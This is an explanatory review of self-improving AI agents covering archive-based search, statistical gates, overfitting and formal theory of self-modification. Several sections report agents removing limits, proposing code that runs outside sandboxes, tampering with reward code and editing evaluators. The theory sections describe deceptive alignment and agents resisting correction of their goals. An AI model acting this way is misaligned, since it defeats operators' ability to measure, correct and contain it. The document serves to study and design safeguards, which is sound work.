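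3. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
4. The system adds the child to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child therefore does not have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Its score matters later, when the system picks parents. On SWE-bench, the best agent descended from two versions, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded those versions and ended that lineage.

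After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The agents began to view files by line numbers and replace particular strings instead of rewriting whole files. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a second model choose the best.

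Zhang and colleagues removed one feature at a time to see what the gains depended on. In one test, the original agent made every edit, so improvements in coding never led to better self-editing. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In another test, the system had no archive and always built on the latest version that could still edit code. It made very little progress on SWE-bench, because a bad edit made later improvements harder.

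The improvements carried over to another language model. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The improvements transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the original's 20.0%.

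### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure turns benchmark logs into an instruction for the next edit. This suits an agent whose task is coding, because a better coder is also better at editing its own code. An agent that gets better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting itself. In *Hyperagents*, a later project also led by Jenny Zhang, the agent can rewrite its whole program, including the improvement procedure.

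Zhang and colleagues tested this on two tasks outside ordinary software work. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the code that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns to move. Each system ran five times, with 100 iterations per run. The table gives the median scores on tasks kept out of the search.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
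|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system significantly outperformed every other system in the table except the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task. The comparison with that version is the most informative, because it tests an editable procedure against a fixed one that suits the task. With five runs each, the difference between them could be due to chance. The results support the claim that an agent can make such adaptations itself, but not that it makes them better than people do.

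The zeros in the paper review column also make the contrast look larger than it is. The original agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the correct format. The systems that stayed at 0.0 probably failed for the same reason in most runs. On coding, the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure was already suitable, and it scored 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Hyperagents scored somewhat lower, at 26.7%, but started from a weaker agent.

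There is better evidence that the improvement procedure itself got better. Zhang and colleagues took procedures that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, froze them, and used them to improve agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the median gain was 0.630 for the transferred agents and 0.0 for the original. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave 0.620, while transferring only the part that does the tasks gave 0.100. In a 200-iteration experiment where the procedure could keep changing, agents with a transferred start reached 0.640 and those without one reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The better procedure saved time, but it may not have eventually led to better agents.

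An agent allowed to edit its improvement procedure does not always do so. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) ran the same system on a set of tasks called Combat, with permission to change its whole repository. None of the changes the system kept were to the improvement procedure, and just over half were to the harness. In three variants that started from an existing harness, a larger share of the kept changes were to the procedure, but the best variant scored 1.326 on held-out tasks, below the original system's 1.433.

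### What these systems keep fixed

Even Hyperagents, which makes much of the system modifiable, kept its evaluation and its rule for choosing parents fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues write that this makes experiments more stable and safer but limits how far the system can modify itself. They report preliminary results on letting agents improve the rule for choosing parents, and leave editable evaluation to future work.

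A measured result is useful evidence for a change only if the change cannot also alter the measurement. In practice, supporters of statistical gates therefore agree with supporters of a fixed core that, for now, the agent should not be able to change its evaluator. They disagree mainly about whether this restriction should be permanent.

Both projects also ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits and kept a record of every version. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that a benchmark may not measure everything people want from an agent, and that repeated self-improvement could worsen any problems the benchmark misses. It mentions the option of an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

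### How chance produces false improvements

Suppose an agent proposes 80 edits, none of which has any effect, and a test with a 5% error rate decides whether to accept each one. On average the test will accept 80 × 0.05 = 4 of them. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.95^80 ≈ 0.98.

Even when a few of the edits are useful, many of the accepted ones can be useless. Suppose 8 of the 80 edits help and the test detects half of them, so 4 useful edits are accepted. At the usual 5% significance level, 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 useless edits also pass on average, so almost half of the accepted changes do nothing.

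A stricter test reduces false acceptances but misses more real improvements. If two versions are equally good, each task that only one of them solves is like a coin toss, so the new version wins all k such tasks with probability 2^−k. At a 5% error rate, five wins and no losses are enough to accept an edit, because 2^−5 is about 3.1%. To keep the total risk of a false acceptance over 80 edits below 5%, the designer could allow each test an error rate of 0.05/80, or 0.0625%. The new version would then need eleven wins and no losses. On a 60-task benchmark, that is a gain of 18 percentage points instead of 8, which few single edits achieve.

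The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents avoid this choice by not requiring a significant result at all. They keep nearly every working version and use scores only to set the odds of becoming a parent. In Hyperagents, the weight of a version with score y and n children is

exp(−(n/8)³) × σ(10(y − ȳ)),

where ȳ is the average of the three highest scores and σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that two versions are equally good, but luck gives one a score of 0.40 and the other 0.30, and that ȳ is 0.40. With no children yet, their weights are 0.50 and 0.27, so the lucky version is nearly twice as likely to become a parent. Once it has twelve children, its weight drops to about 0.02, and the other version becomes far more likely to be the next parent.

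A lucky score also does less lasting damage than a tampered one, because each child of a lucky version is tested afresh and usually scores close to its real ability. Noise therefore does fairly little harm during a search that keeps an archive. It matters more at the end, when someone picks the highest scorer to use, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

### Certificates that limit the total error

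A system that replaces its current version with each accepted change has no archive to fall back on, so a false acceptance matters more. Wu and colleagues treat the acceptable risk as a budget. If test k has an error rate of δ(k), the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most

δ(1) + δ(2) + δ(3) + …

and the designer chooses error rates that add up to no more than a chosen limit, such as 5%. The tests must remain valid given everything that happened before them. Wu and colleagues also separate the search for a change from its confirmation, so that results which suggested an edit do not count again as proof that it works.

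Equal shares work only if the designer knows how many tests there will be. For an agent that may go on improving indefinitely, Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses shares that keep shrinking:

δ(k) = δ0 / (3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²).

With a total budget δ0 of 5%, the first test is allowed an error rate of about 3.1%, the tenth about 0.026% and the eightieth about 0.001%. By the coin-toss calculation above, the eightieth edit would need 17 wins and no losses. The schedule keeps the total risk within its limit however many tests are run, but later improvements need much stronger evidence to be accepted.

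Checking the results too often can also cause errors. An agent that looks at the score after every task and stops as soon as the new version seems better will accept useless changes more often than the stated error rate allows. An anytime-valid test keeps the error rate within the stated limit however often the agent looks and whenever it stops.

An agent can use a bet to test a change and stop at any time. It starts with one unit of money and, on each task that only one version solves, stakes half of its current amount on the new version. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the versions are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, and Ville's inequality implies that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The agent can therefore accept the change when the money reaches 20 units. This takes eight straight wins, since 1.5^8 is about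 25.6, whereas the ordinary test needed five. The three additional wins are needed because the agent can stop at any time.

Sengupta's system, SEA, applies such a test to edits of the harness. The edits can change how many steps the agent may take, how long it may explore before it has to edit a file, and its guidance on strategy. SEA runs the current and the edited harness on the same tasks with matching random settings. It calculates a lower limit L on the average gain, which holds at every stage of testing, and accepts the edit if

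L − εW ≥ −c.

W measures how far the edit shifts the distribution of rewards, ε measures how strongly the agent's own changes affect the conditions in which it is tested, and c is a small constant tolerance. If the edit fails the test, SEA keeps the current harness and writes a certificate that records the decision and the error budget used.

The formula is less certain than it looks. Sengupta states that the statistical tools have published proofs, but he calls it an open conjecture that they still work together when an agent proposes its own edits and generates its own data. Designers also have to supply ε, which SEA cannot reliably estimate during a run.

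The experiments provide little evidence of how well the gate selects edits. Sengupta turned it off in the main runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other scheduled mechanisms combined. When he ran it alone, it accepted no edits. That run solved 36 of 52 SWE-bench tasks and a control run solved 29, a gap of 13 percentage points, even though both runs had the same effective configuration.

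This accident is strong evidence that developers need repeated runs or some kind of gate. With its other mechanisms combined, SEA solved 34 tasks, five more than the control, and Sengupta attributes the gain to those mechanisms. A gain of four tasks on a second model also suggests that they help. But chance produced a difference of more than five tasks between the two nearly identical runs, and each result comes from a single run, as Sengupta acknowledges.

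Even a perfect certificate would limit only useless changes. A harmful change could still be accepted if it actually raised the score, such as one that lets the agent read a user's passwords to fix more bugs. Designers who rely on measured results therefore still need a permission layer or a test that measures the harm.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Testing every edit takes a lot of compute, and a single score may not show what went wrong. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecaster to Hyperagents that predicts the result of each benchmark task before the system runs it. The forecaster, a program that calls a frozen language model, reads the proposed edit, the parent agent's results and the history of earlier edits. It can predict whether an answer will be wrong or missing. Both score zero, but they need different repairs.

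The agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise its edit if the predicted score, corrected for the forecaster's average error, is lower than the parent's actual score. The system then tests the result whatever the new forecast is, so the forecaster cannot block an edit. "Harmful" here means only that an edit is likely to lower the score. Xataka, a Spanish technology news site, describes an edit that left some instructions outside their quotation marks, causing a syntax error. The agent had noticed the error but used up its tool calls before fixing it. The forecast of unfinished tasks led to a revision, and the corrected version solved 11 tasks.

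The original agent solved 16.27% of 166 coding tasks kept out of the search. Over five runs, the median gain was 13.25 percentage points (about 22 tasks) with the forecaster and 5.42 points (about 9 tasks) without it. Forecasts also helped when both systems revised every edit once, so asking the agent to reconsider every edit does not explain the benefit.

However, much of the advantage came from using more tokens. Over 40 rounds, the average of the best score found so far was 46% higher with the forecaster, but Xataka reports that those rounds used about 170 million tokens with it and 49 million without it. When Xie and colleagues gave both systems the same number of tokens, the advantage fell to 10.9%.

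The agent can also modify the forecaster by proposing a new version every five rounds. The system compares the old and new versions' forecasts on the next five rounds of edits, and adopts the new version only if its task forecasts are more accurate and its score forecasts are no worse. In 19 of 28 such comparisons on coding, the new version's task forecasts were more accurate. The system discards any edits to the forecaster during ordinary rounds, so an agent cannot change itself and the forecast about that change in the same step. Unlike an evaluator, a forecaster can safely change in this way because its predictions are soon checked against results it does not produce.

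### Gains that do not carry over to new tasks

A change can raise a score reliably and still be of little use. If an agent adds advice that applies only to the benchmark's tasks, its score will rise, and repeating the test will confirm the gain. This is overfitting, and smaller error rates do not prevent it.

On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, the gain was smaller but still substantial, at 16.5 points. Some of the difference may be luck, because the search picked the version with the highest score on those 50 tasks, and some may be overfitting.

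Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether changing the harness was worth the computation it used. They compared an automatic method for improving harnesses with simply making several attempts at each task. Each approach was allowed five rounds or attempts on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across three models.

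| Method | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five attempts with the original harness, then choose one | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| One attempt with the evolved harness | 67.4 | 69.7 |

Without test results to learn from, changing the harness did not help on average, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. The column with access to the tests is less fair to the evolved harness, because the 82.0% comes from using the tests to pick a successful attempt out of five, while the evolved harness got only one try. Counting all the attempts made during its evolution raises its score to 79.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain came from making many attempts. A good harness could still be useful for later tasks that have no tests to choose between attempts, but they found its advantage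 did not generalise to held-out tasks.

The same method did much better on long games. It beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and by 11% on EdgeBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit it because they give detailed feedback, leave plenty of room for improvement and require adaptation to unfamiliar rules. These gains came from adapting the harness to each game, so they do not show that one harness would help with all the games.

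*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates gains into overfitting, additional computation and a remainder that might generalise. It covers 11 models and three methods of improving harnesses. In 21 settings with statistically significant gains on the search tasks, overfitting and additional computation accounted for a large share of those gains. Validation scores did not reliably prevent overfitting, so designers can expect less protection from a gate like Shah and Kathrotia's validation step.

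Other experiments found gains that did carry over. *Raven* (2026) reports improvements of up to 15.4 percentage points on the held-out tasks of all seven benchmarks it covers, with the same frozen model throughout. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness that had evolved with GPT-5.4 also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, by 8 points on the tasks used in the search but by only 3.4 on the held-out ones.

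The range of tasks used in the search may explain part of the disagreement. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evolved a harness on three tasks about optimising computer systems. Results improved most on those three tasks, less on others of the same kind, and not clearly on unrelated ones. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore mixes five benchmarks in each round of training, so that an edit has to work for all of them. It tests the result on held-out tasks and on five other benchmarks not used in the first stage.

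A designer who takes this advice has to keep more things fixed. An agent that can edit its whole harness needs three sets of tasks that it cannot alter: one for the search, one for deciding which changes to keep, and one that influences neither the search nor those decisions.

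## The case that fixed code cannot hold an agent's values in place

Operators can lock test tasks, a grader, a list of permissions or a log because each is stored in a file. An agent's values, meaning whatever makes it favour some outcomes over others, are harder to locate. In an agent that runs on a language model, they depend on the model's weights, and no file or module holds them separately from everything else the model learned. Supporters of the fourth position, which is to secure the learned values first, therefore argue that an immutable core protects the wrong thing. The agent's aims can change while the code around the model stays the same, and locking the weights may preserve aims that were wrong from the start.

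### Agents with a separate utility function

Much of the theory of self-modification describes a simpler kind of agent, whose values are a utility function that it can inspect and replace. Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, because a new goal would change everything the agent did afterwards. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript covering the same argument, gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against its original goal, so if it foresees this, it will refuse the change.

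Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding time during which the stored function equals zero. It might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and reveal it to others to deter attacks.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In one version of their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function for the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less:

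V = u(1) + γu(2) + γ²u(3) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues define three types of agent by how they evaluate a possible change:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current function, but predicts its later actions as if the change would not affect them.
- A realistic agent also uses its current function, and correctly predicts how the changed agent would act.

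Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.6 per step by playing properly. After the replacement, it would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | What the agent does |
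|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either, because both look equally good |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The realistic agent's 1.5 consists of 0.6 for the current move and 0.9 for everything after it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal starting policy never makes a change that leads it to act worse by its original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as one that saves computing time. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain to do so, and Schmidhuber uses the same reasoning in his argument about rewrites of u.

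A rational agent therefore declines to corrupt its utility function if it foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present function. The theorem also requires that a self-change affect the world only through the agent's later actions. Omohundro's revenge example violates this condition because the agent's new desire for revenge changes how other agents behave when they see it.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions are self-modifications. A coding agent may not know this if, for instance, a small edit to a skill also changes which plug-ins load. The theorem does not cover changes to the function's inputs, so the chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins it had not earned. And if the designers specified the function badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct the function.

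### How small mistakes can grow

The realistic agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but let the agent choose actions slightly worse than the best. If ε limits the size of this error, the value the agent may have lost after t steps of possible self-modification is at most

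min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at step 1 to about 0.07 at step 20 and 10 at step 67, which is the total value available.

The loss can grow this much because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, losing everything from step 67 onwards counts as only 10 × 0.9^66, or slightly less than 0.01. The agent could therefore accept a change to itself that ruins all its work from then on and stay within its permitted error.

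A mistake in the utility function, by contrast, does not get worse over time, because the agent keeps the same slightly wrong goal. If the function is off by at most ε and the agent optimises it perfectly, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2 in this example, however long the agent runs.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside. But their result makes Omohundro's argument much less reassuring, because real agents make mistakes when they edit themselves, as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

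### What training leaves in the weights

Language models also differ from these theoretical agents in a more basic way: nobody writes their utility functions. Developers choose a training objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the model scores well on it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that the trained model does not necessarily pursue that objective.

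Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the base objective. If the model searches through possible plans and picks the best by some standard, they call that standard its mesa-objective. Training favours a mesa-objective that leads to good scores in the situations training covers, but the two objectives may conflict elsewhere. A model may also learn useful habits instead of a way to search for plans. It then has no mesa-objective, so there is no goal inside it to lock.

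Suppose developers train an agent to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and both would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that learned to go to red things will walk past the doors. Its weights, and therefore its values, haven't changed since training ended, so the values it learned already differed from the ones the developers intended.

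Omohundro's argument then becomes a reason for concern, because an agent that protects its goals will protect the ones it learned. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its learned goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent knows what training rewards, that it will run five times, and that developers can change it only after the first two runs.

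If the agent goes to B in the first run, the developers will change its goal, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, they will leave its goal alone, and it can reach B in the other three. The agent therefore best achieves its own goal by behaving well until the developers can no longer change it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The agent must have a goal that extends beyond the next update, partly understand the training objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. The example shows that such behaviour could be rational, but not that training produces such agents.

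Locking the weights after the second run would make matters worse here, because it would remove the threat that kept the agent going to A.

### Writing the values down

Omohundro recognised that a system's first goals might be "buried, encoded in an algorithm". He expected a self-improving system to state them clearly, so that its later versions would serve the same goals. He also expected it to remove inconsistencies, because an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste its resources travelling in circles forever.

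A language-model agent could write its values in a file, and operators could lock the file, as OpenParallax does with SOUL.md. The file would contain either the values the agent had learned, including any mistakes, or the values its developers wanted it to have. Either way, the model would still have to interpret the text and act on it.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested how well coding agents keep to constraints written in their system prompts. The tests set usefulness against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. Under adversarial pressure that appealed to a safety-related value, the agents broke the constraints increasingly often over time. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied strictly without pressure but was still vulnerable to it. GPT-5 mini drifted most strongly towards the safety-related values, while Grok Code Fast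 1 drifted away from privacy.

The pattern suggests that the models' learned preferences competed with the written text, and that an attacker could exploit this by appealing to a value the model already holds. A rule could stay unchanged and still lose influence over the agent during a long task.

### Yudkowsky's objection to protected code

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to protected code long before there were language-model agents. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, discusses a "seed AI", which can read and rewrite its own source code, and asks how to keep it "Friendly", meaning that it benefits people and does not harm them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

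1. A mature seed AI does not have to obey a line of code just because a programmer wrote it. The line is only evidence that the programmer thought it was a good idea.
2. The AI keeps features that serve its goals. If someone replaces its fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, it will eventually restore the fast one.
3. A rule that conflicts with its goals has no such support, so the AI will remove the rule once it notices the conflict.
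4. Programmers can add another rule to protect the first, but that rule needs protection too. Every gain in the AI's intelligence then becomes a threat to the rules.

Yudkowsky writes that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and concludes that programmers should build an AI that wants to keep its goals.

The third step assumes that the AI can change the rule. This follows from Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI, which has full access to its own code. He also considers it cautious to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an advanced AI. His argument is strong against a prohibition in the agent's prompt, memory or editable code, where EURISKO's first safeguards were. It is much weaker against a permission layer on another machine, because an agent that disagrees with a rule may still be unable to delete it.

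Because a rational agent may resist correction, Yudkowsky also proposes that the AI treat the goals its programmers wrote as evidence about the right goals, and remain uncertain about them. Such an AI would have a reason to let programmers find and fix its mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that in some designs of this kind, learning about values changes the utility function itself. A realistic agent then has an incentive to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current function. The designers would instead need one stable function under which the agent acts on the best available evidence about what people want.

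Yudkowsky accepts safeguards but objects to using them as a substitute for good values. He argues that a new, untested AI that really is Friendly should agree that it might contain errors, and should therefore accept a safeguard that slightly hampers a Friendly AI but greatly hampers an unfriendly one.

### Three meanings of an immutable core

People who propose an immutable core to keep an agent's values in place could mean frozen weights, a fixed outside check, or a behavioural property that every version must preserve. Each needs a different mechanism, and the objection from learned values affects each differently.

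**Frozen weights** are easy to define, and an operator can check them by comparing their hash with a stored copy. But what an agent does depends on its weights and on everything the model reads, so its behaviour in round t has the form

b(t) = g(w, m(t), e(t)),

where w is the frozen weights, m(t) is the modifiable part of the harness and e(t) is the agent's surroundings. A new prompt or memory can change b, including which requests the agent refuses, although w stays the same. The maze agent shows that a change in e can do so too. Freezing w therefore preserves the model but not its conduct. It also prevents the agent from improving through further training.

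A fixed outside check belongs in f. It can block an action, such as sending a file to an unknown address, based on the action's type or target and without information about why the agent attempted it. The check does not contain the agent's values, and it still works if they change.

To check whether an action has good aims, designers would probably need a second trained model, and they would then have to ask what that model had learned. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar problem for training methods that look inside a model for a wrong objective. The system that does the searching may itself need training by another system, and the same fault could arise there.

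**A preserved behavioural property** is a requirement, not a component, so there is nothing to lock. If φ stands for a property such as "never reveals a password", the requirement is

φ(m(t), f) is true for every t.

This is a coherent aim, and it comes closest to what people mean by keeping values in place. Enforcing it requires a proof or a protected test for each new version.

*SAHOO* (2026) proposes requirements of this kind for systems that repeatedly improve themselves. A "Goal Drift Index" must stay below a learned threshold, a score for keeping explicit constraints must stay at or near 1, and the risk of falling back to a worse version must stay within a limit. The system should pause if that risk is high. *SAHOO* treats any constraint violation as a direct breach, but a score near 1 could still allow a few violations.

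A drift measure also depends on which versions it compares. If each version may answer 1% of test questions differently from its parent, up to half the answers could differ from the original agent's after 50 rounds. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this, but would also count intended improvements as drift. Neither comparison can detect an aim that was wrong at the start, so the maze agent that goes to red things would show no drift.

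Tests also cover only some situations. If a version reveals no passwords in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 similar requests a day might reveal a password about 30 times daily. A deceptively aligned agent would be even harder to catch, because it would behave well whenever it recognised a test.

Properties that ordinary code enforces, such as a permission check before every file access, avoid these difficulties. An agent's concern for the user's privacy is subject to them, at least with current methods, because it depends on what the model learned.

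### The reply that a boundary limits effects

Defenders of a fixed core can accept nearly all of this. Their reply is that a boundary does not need to contain the agent's values, because its job is to limit what the agent can do. Let A be the set of actions that the permission layer allows, and let harm(a) be the harm that action a could cause. If nothing bypasses the layer, any action the agent takes satisfies

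harm(a) ≤ the largest harm of any action in A.

A limit on an agent's access does not depend on the agent's values. A coding agent without network access cannot send a user's passwords over the network, whether it learned the right values, the wrong ones or none. This holds even if its weights, prompt or goal change. A designer who relied on good values alone would have to show that they had survived every such change.

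The reply also applies to Omohundro's main examples of how an agent might get round a barrier. He doubted that designers could stop a powerful system from improving itself, because it could build other agents to do the forbidden computation, or add an interpreter and change the program running on it instead of its own source code. Both methods get round a ban on editing particular code but do not by themselves defeat a limit on effects, because the new agents and the interpreted program would still have to go through the permission layer to open a file or reach the network.

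A boundary also keeps correction possible, whereas Tětek and colleagues' results assume no correction. Suppose that operators in their example restored the original agent every 20 steps. The first restoration would undo a self-change made at step 1 before it could cause ruin at step 67, and the limit on the loss would stay near 0.07 instead of rising to 10. The operators would need a stored copy and a stop mechanism that the agent could not alter, but they would not need to know how its values had changed.

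Finally, defenders can point out that developers can secure the values first only if they can tell when the values are secure. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that selecting models by their internal workings was out of reach, mainly because people could not see well enough how the models worked. Until developers can verify a model's values, they need protection in case those values are wrong, and the Friendly AI that Yudkowsky describes would agree.

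The reply assumes that the boundary holds, but Omohundro argues more broadly that a capable agent will treat any barrier to its goals as a problem to solve. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a deceptive agent might exploit a flaw in the software it runs on, or manipulate the people who can change its permissions.

The boundary also doesn't protect against harm from permitted actions. An agent that only writes code in a closed folder can still write a program with a hidden fault, which a user may later run elsewhere. If a company lets an agent make payments of up to $10,000, the permission layer can enforce that limit and restrict who receives the money, but it usually cannot determine whether a particular payment serves the company. Adding useful actions to A makes the outcome depend more on the agent's values.

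## Whether self-improving agents tamper when tested

How much a boundary matters in practice depends partly on how often agents try to change what it protects. Shah and Kathrotia write that self-improving agents frequently weaken tests or edit scoring scripts when they have write access to those files, but they give no rate. Other researchers have measured rates of such behaviour from about 0.1% to 85%, though they counted very different things, and only some studied agents that carry their changes into later rounds.

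### Early tests of sandboxes and rewards

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early self-improving program around a frozen language model. The program, called an improver, prompts the model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. It can also work on its own code, so each round produces a new improver.

The improver had limits on how often it could call the model and the scoring function. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits, most generated programs followed them at first. But programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. The model also often removed the written limits when it revised the improver, with the stated aim of simplifying the code.

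Zelikman and colleagues also measured a more serious change, running code outside a sandbox. They added a setting that made new code run in the sandbox, asked the model for 10,000 separate revisions of the original improver, and searched the text for signs that the code would run outside it. They found such signs in 0.42% of GPT-4's revisions and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. Adding a warning not to change the setting did not lower the rates, which were then 0.46% and 0.17%, though neither increase was statistically significant. The reason stated in the model's comments was usually efficiency.

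Zelikman and colleagues never ran the code, so these figures count proposals rather than actual escapes. Their text search could flag code that would never execute and miss code with different wording. Every revision also started from the same improver, so the experiment covers only one generation. If each new candidate had an independent 0.42% chance of leaving the sandbox, a search through 100 candidates would have about a 34% chance of producing at least one that did.

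In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied reward tampering, in which a model changes the code that calculates its reward. They trained models on tasks that rewarded milder kinds of gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and then gave them access to their own reward code. The models rewrote the code in a small share of trials, although they had never been trained to do so. This shows that rewarding milder gaming can lead a model to tamper with its reward. The result is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents tamper, because the researchers deliberately encouraged gaming during training.

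### Locked and unlocked evaluators

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compared agents with and without a locked evaluator. The agents edited programs that train machine-learning models to get a higher test score. The three tasks were to predict credit risk, recognise images and judge whether short texts were positive or negative. The study checked whether agents cheated by changing the code that calculates or reports the score, or by using the test data during training.

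Each episode started with a new copy of the files. When the evaluator was locked, the score came from a clean copy of the evaluator outside the agent's workspace, so the agent could edit its own copy without affecting the score. Some episodes used a script that always attempted both kinds of cheating. In others, ordinary language-model agents were asked to improve the score, with no suggestion to cheat.

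| Protection | Scripted changes to the evaluator that succeeded | Scripted uses of test data that succeeded | Ordinary episodes with successful cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No test data during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Therefore, neither locking the evaluator nor blocking access to the test data is enough to protect both. The zeros for the locked evaluator follow from its design, so they are less informative than the result for the unlocked evaluator, which ordinary agents tampered with in half of their episodes. These agents made no recorded attempt to use the test data, but the logging could miss files they opened through a separate program.

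The 50% rate may mostly reflect how Atinafu and Cohen set up the agents. Both language models had exactly the same rate, and each ran in two agent designs for an equal number of episodes. This would happen if one design always changed the evaluator and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen do not report results separately for each design, which leaves this possibility open. The models were also small by current standards, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

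The definition of an attempt is also broad, since it includes any proposed edit to the main evaluation script, even a harmless one. However, when the evaluator was unlocked, the reported scores were often well above the trusted ones, which means many of the edits inflated the results.

It is also unclear whether the lock stopped agents from trying to tamper or only from succeeding. According to the abstract, locking eliminated tampering attempts, but according to the discussion, agents made attempts in half of the episodes and successes fell to zero. The lock also increased ordinary agents' median running time by roughly 25–31%.

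Newer models also take shortcuts when these are easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and used two language models to judge the runs. The judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, and the rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%. A validation rule in the prompt reduced the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. One of the judges, GPT-5.4, was also one of the agents tested. Because the shortcuts were planted, the rates are a poor guide to how often agents would find shortcuts on their own.

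Evaluators have seen similar behaviour without planting anything. NIST, the US standards institute, cites observations by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In METR's software and AI research tests, models tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or scoring code, among other methods, and often succeeded. But neither METR's observations nor the *BAITBENCH* results concern agents that pass changes to later versions of themselves.

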